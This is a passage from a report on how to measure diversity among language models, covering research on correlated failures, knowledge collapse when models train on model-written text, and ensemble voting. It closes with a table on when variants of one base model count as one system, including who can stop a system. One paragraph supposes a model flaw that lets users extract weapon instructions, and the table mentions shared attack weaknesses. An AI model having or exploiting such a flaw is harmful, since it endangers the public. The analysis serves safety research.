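The analyst has to choose the scaling factor *u*. Two models at a distance of 1 count as 1.05 systems when *u* is 0.1 and as 1.91 when *u* is 3, so an effective number is hard to interpret without the value of *u*. The measure is also calculated only from pairs of models, so like Kish's formula, it can't show how often all the models fail together.

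### Predicting shared failures from ordinary writing

Measuring shared errors directly takes many questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tested whether models' ordinary writing can be used to predict which models will fail together. They start from the ecological idea that spare parts protect a system only if they respond differently to whatever disturbs it. In their view, anyone who measures diversity should first say which failure it is supposed to guard against.

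They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. Compressors save space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If *C* is the compressed size, then:

distance = (*C*(both texts) − *C*(smaller)) ÷ *C*(larger)

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 900 bytes together, they share no patterns that the compressor can use, and the distance is (900 − 400) ÷ 500 = 1. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. Two answers can also seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predicted.

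Next, the researchers gave the models ten sets of test questions, with five attempts at each question. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They corrected this for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer.

Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjustment for accuracy and similarity in meaning. It was negative on all ten tests, though on six of them the interval included zero. The corrected rate of shared failure fell by 48%, from 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 in the group with the least similar. When Tieman and Markou grouped pairs by similarity in meaning instead, the rate hardly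 changed (0.141 to 0.139), so two models can evidently write about different things and still share failures.

The effect is real but modest, since squaring −0.216 gives about 0.05, meaning the measure explains roughly 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the adjustments. The 48% figure looks more impressive because it compares averages at the two extremes. The result also depends on the analysis. Without the correction for scrambled text, greater distance was associated with slightly more shared failure, and different ways of adjusting for accuracy changed one version of the estimate from −0.026 to −0.143. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this distance makes a group of them more reliable.

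Counting providers or families would be much simpler. Tieman and Markou argue that such counts may overstate diversity, but they rely on earlier work by Kim and Goel and their colleagues, and they didn't test the counts against their own measure. Other evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or architecture. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish correlation within families from correlation between them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that family didn't simply explain shared errors, although it made a difference of 0.19 on one dataset. "Family" in such studies often means a brand, so a weak effect there doesn't imply a weak effect among variants of one base model. A direct comparison would include shared provider, shared base model and compression distance in one analysis to test which best predicts failures on new questions.

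### When more distinct systems don't help

Repeatedly training models on model-written text can make their output narrower and less accurate. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several models slows this decline. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small base model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, and divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among the copies for fine-tuning. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

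A single model had the best average over the first two or three rounds but then quickly got worse. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, four models did best with either base model.

Sixteen models did worse than four because each was trained on less text, about 50,000 tokens instead of 200,000. Having too few models is also a problem, because a model that learns only from its own text cannot recover information it has lost. Models trained on different text can supply what others lack, and this benefit grows with each round, so the best number of models rose as training continued. For models almost three times as large, the best number over ten rounds was sixteen, the most that Hodel and West tried.

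The limit on useful diversity came largely from splitting a fixed amount of data among the models. When two models received the same data instead of separate shares, a pair with different bases consistently did better than a pair with the same base, so a second base seems to contribute something that another copy of the first doesn't.

Hodel and West also report an effective number, but their formula treats every variant as fully distinct, so sixteen copies count as sixteen. A formula that accounted for similarity would count four copies with a similarity of 0.9 to one another as 1.08, and sixteen as 1.10. Their result is about how many models to train from one base, and it doesn't show that four independent AI systems are better than sixteen.

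Extra systems can also be worse than the ones people already have. On one of Kohli's datasets, the majority vote of nine judges was right 77.7% of the time, while the best judge alone was right 84.2%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used copies of just one of the five, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

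Diversity increases some dangers. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets a user extract instructions for a weapon, and one flawed model is enough for a disaster. The chance that at least one model has the flaw is 1% for ten identical copies and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, for ten independent models.

### One system or many?

Whether variants of one base model should be counted as one system or several depends on which trait is being compared and how much their makers have changed them. The evidence is most limited for weaknesses, because the attack experiments described earlier didn't compare variants of one base model with unrelated models.

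| Respect | How to measure it | How variants of one base tend to count |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare the weights directly, or use an ancestry test if they aren't public | As one family, even after training has changed most of the weights slightly |
| Errors | Correlate mistakes on the same questions and calculate an effective number | Close to one after light changes; uncertain after heavy retraining. Unrelated models often count as only two or three |
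| Weaknesses | Find the fewest distinct attacks that break a chosen share of the models | Probably as few, especially for faults that nobody has trained against |
| Dispositions, including aims | Compare behaviour on ordinary requests, under pressure and after a little further training | As one for quantized copies; as many where owners have deliberately retrained behaviour, though further training may undo the difference |
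| Control | Count the owners who can each change, restrict or stop a system without anyone else's permission | As many if the owners hold the weights; closer to one if a single developer hosts them all |
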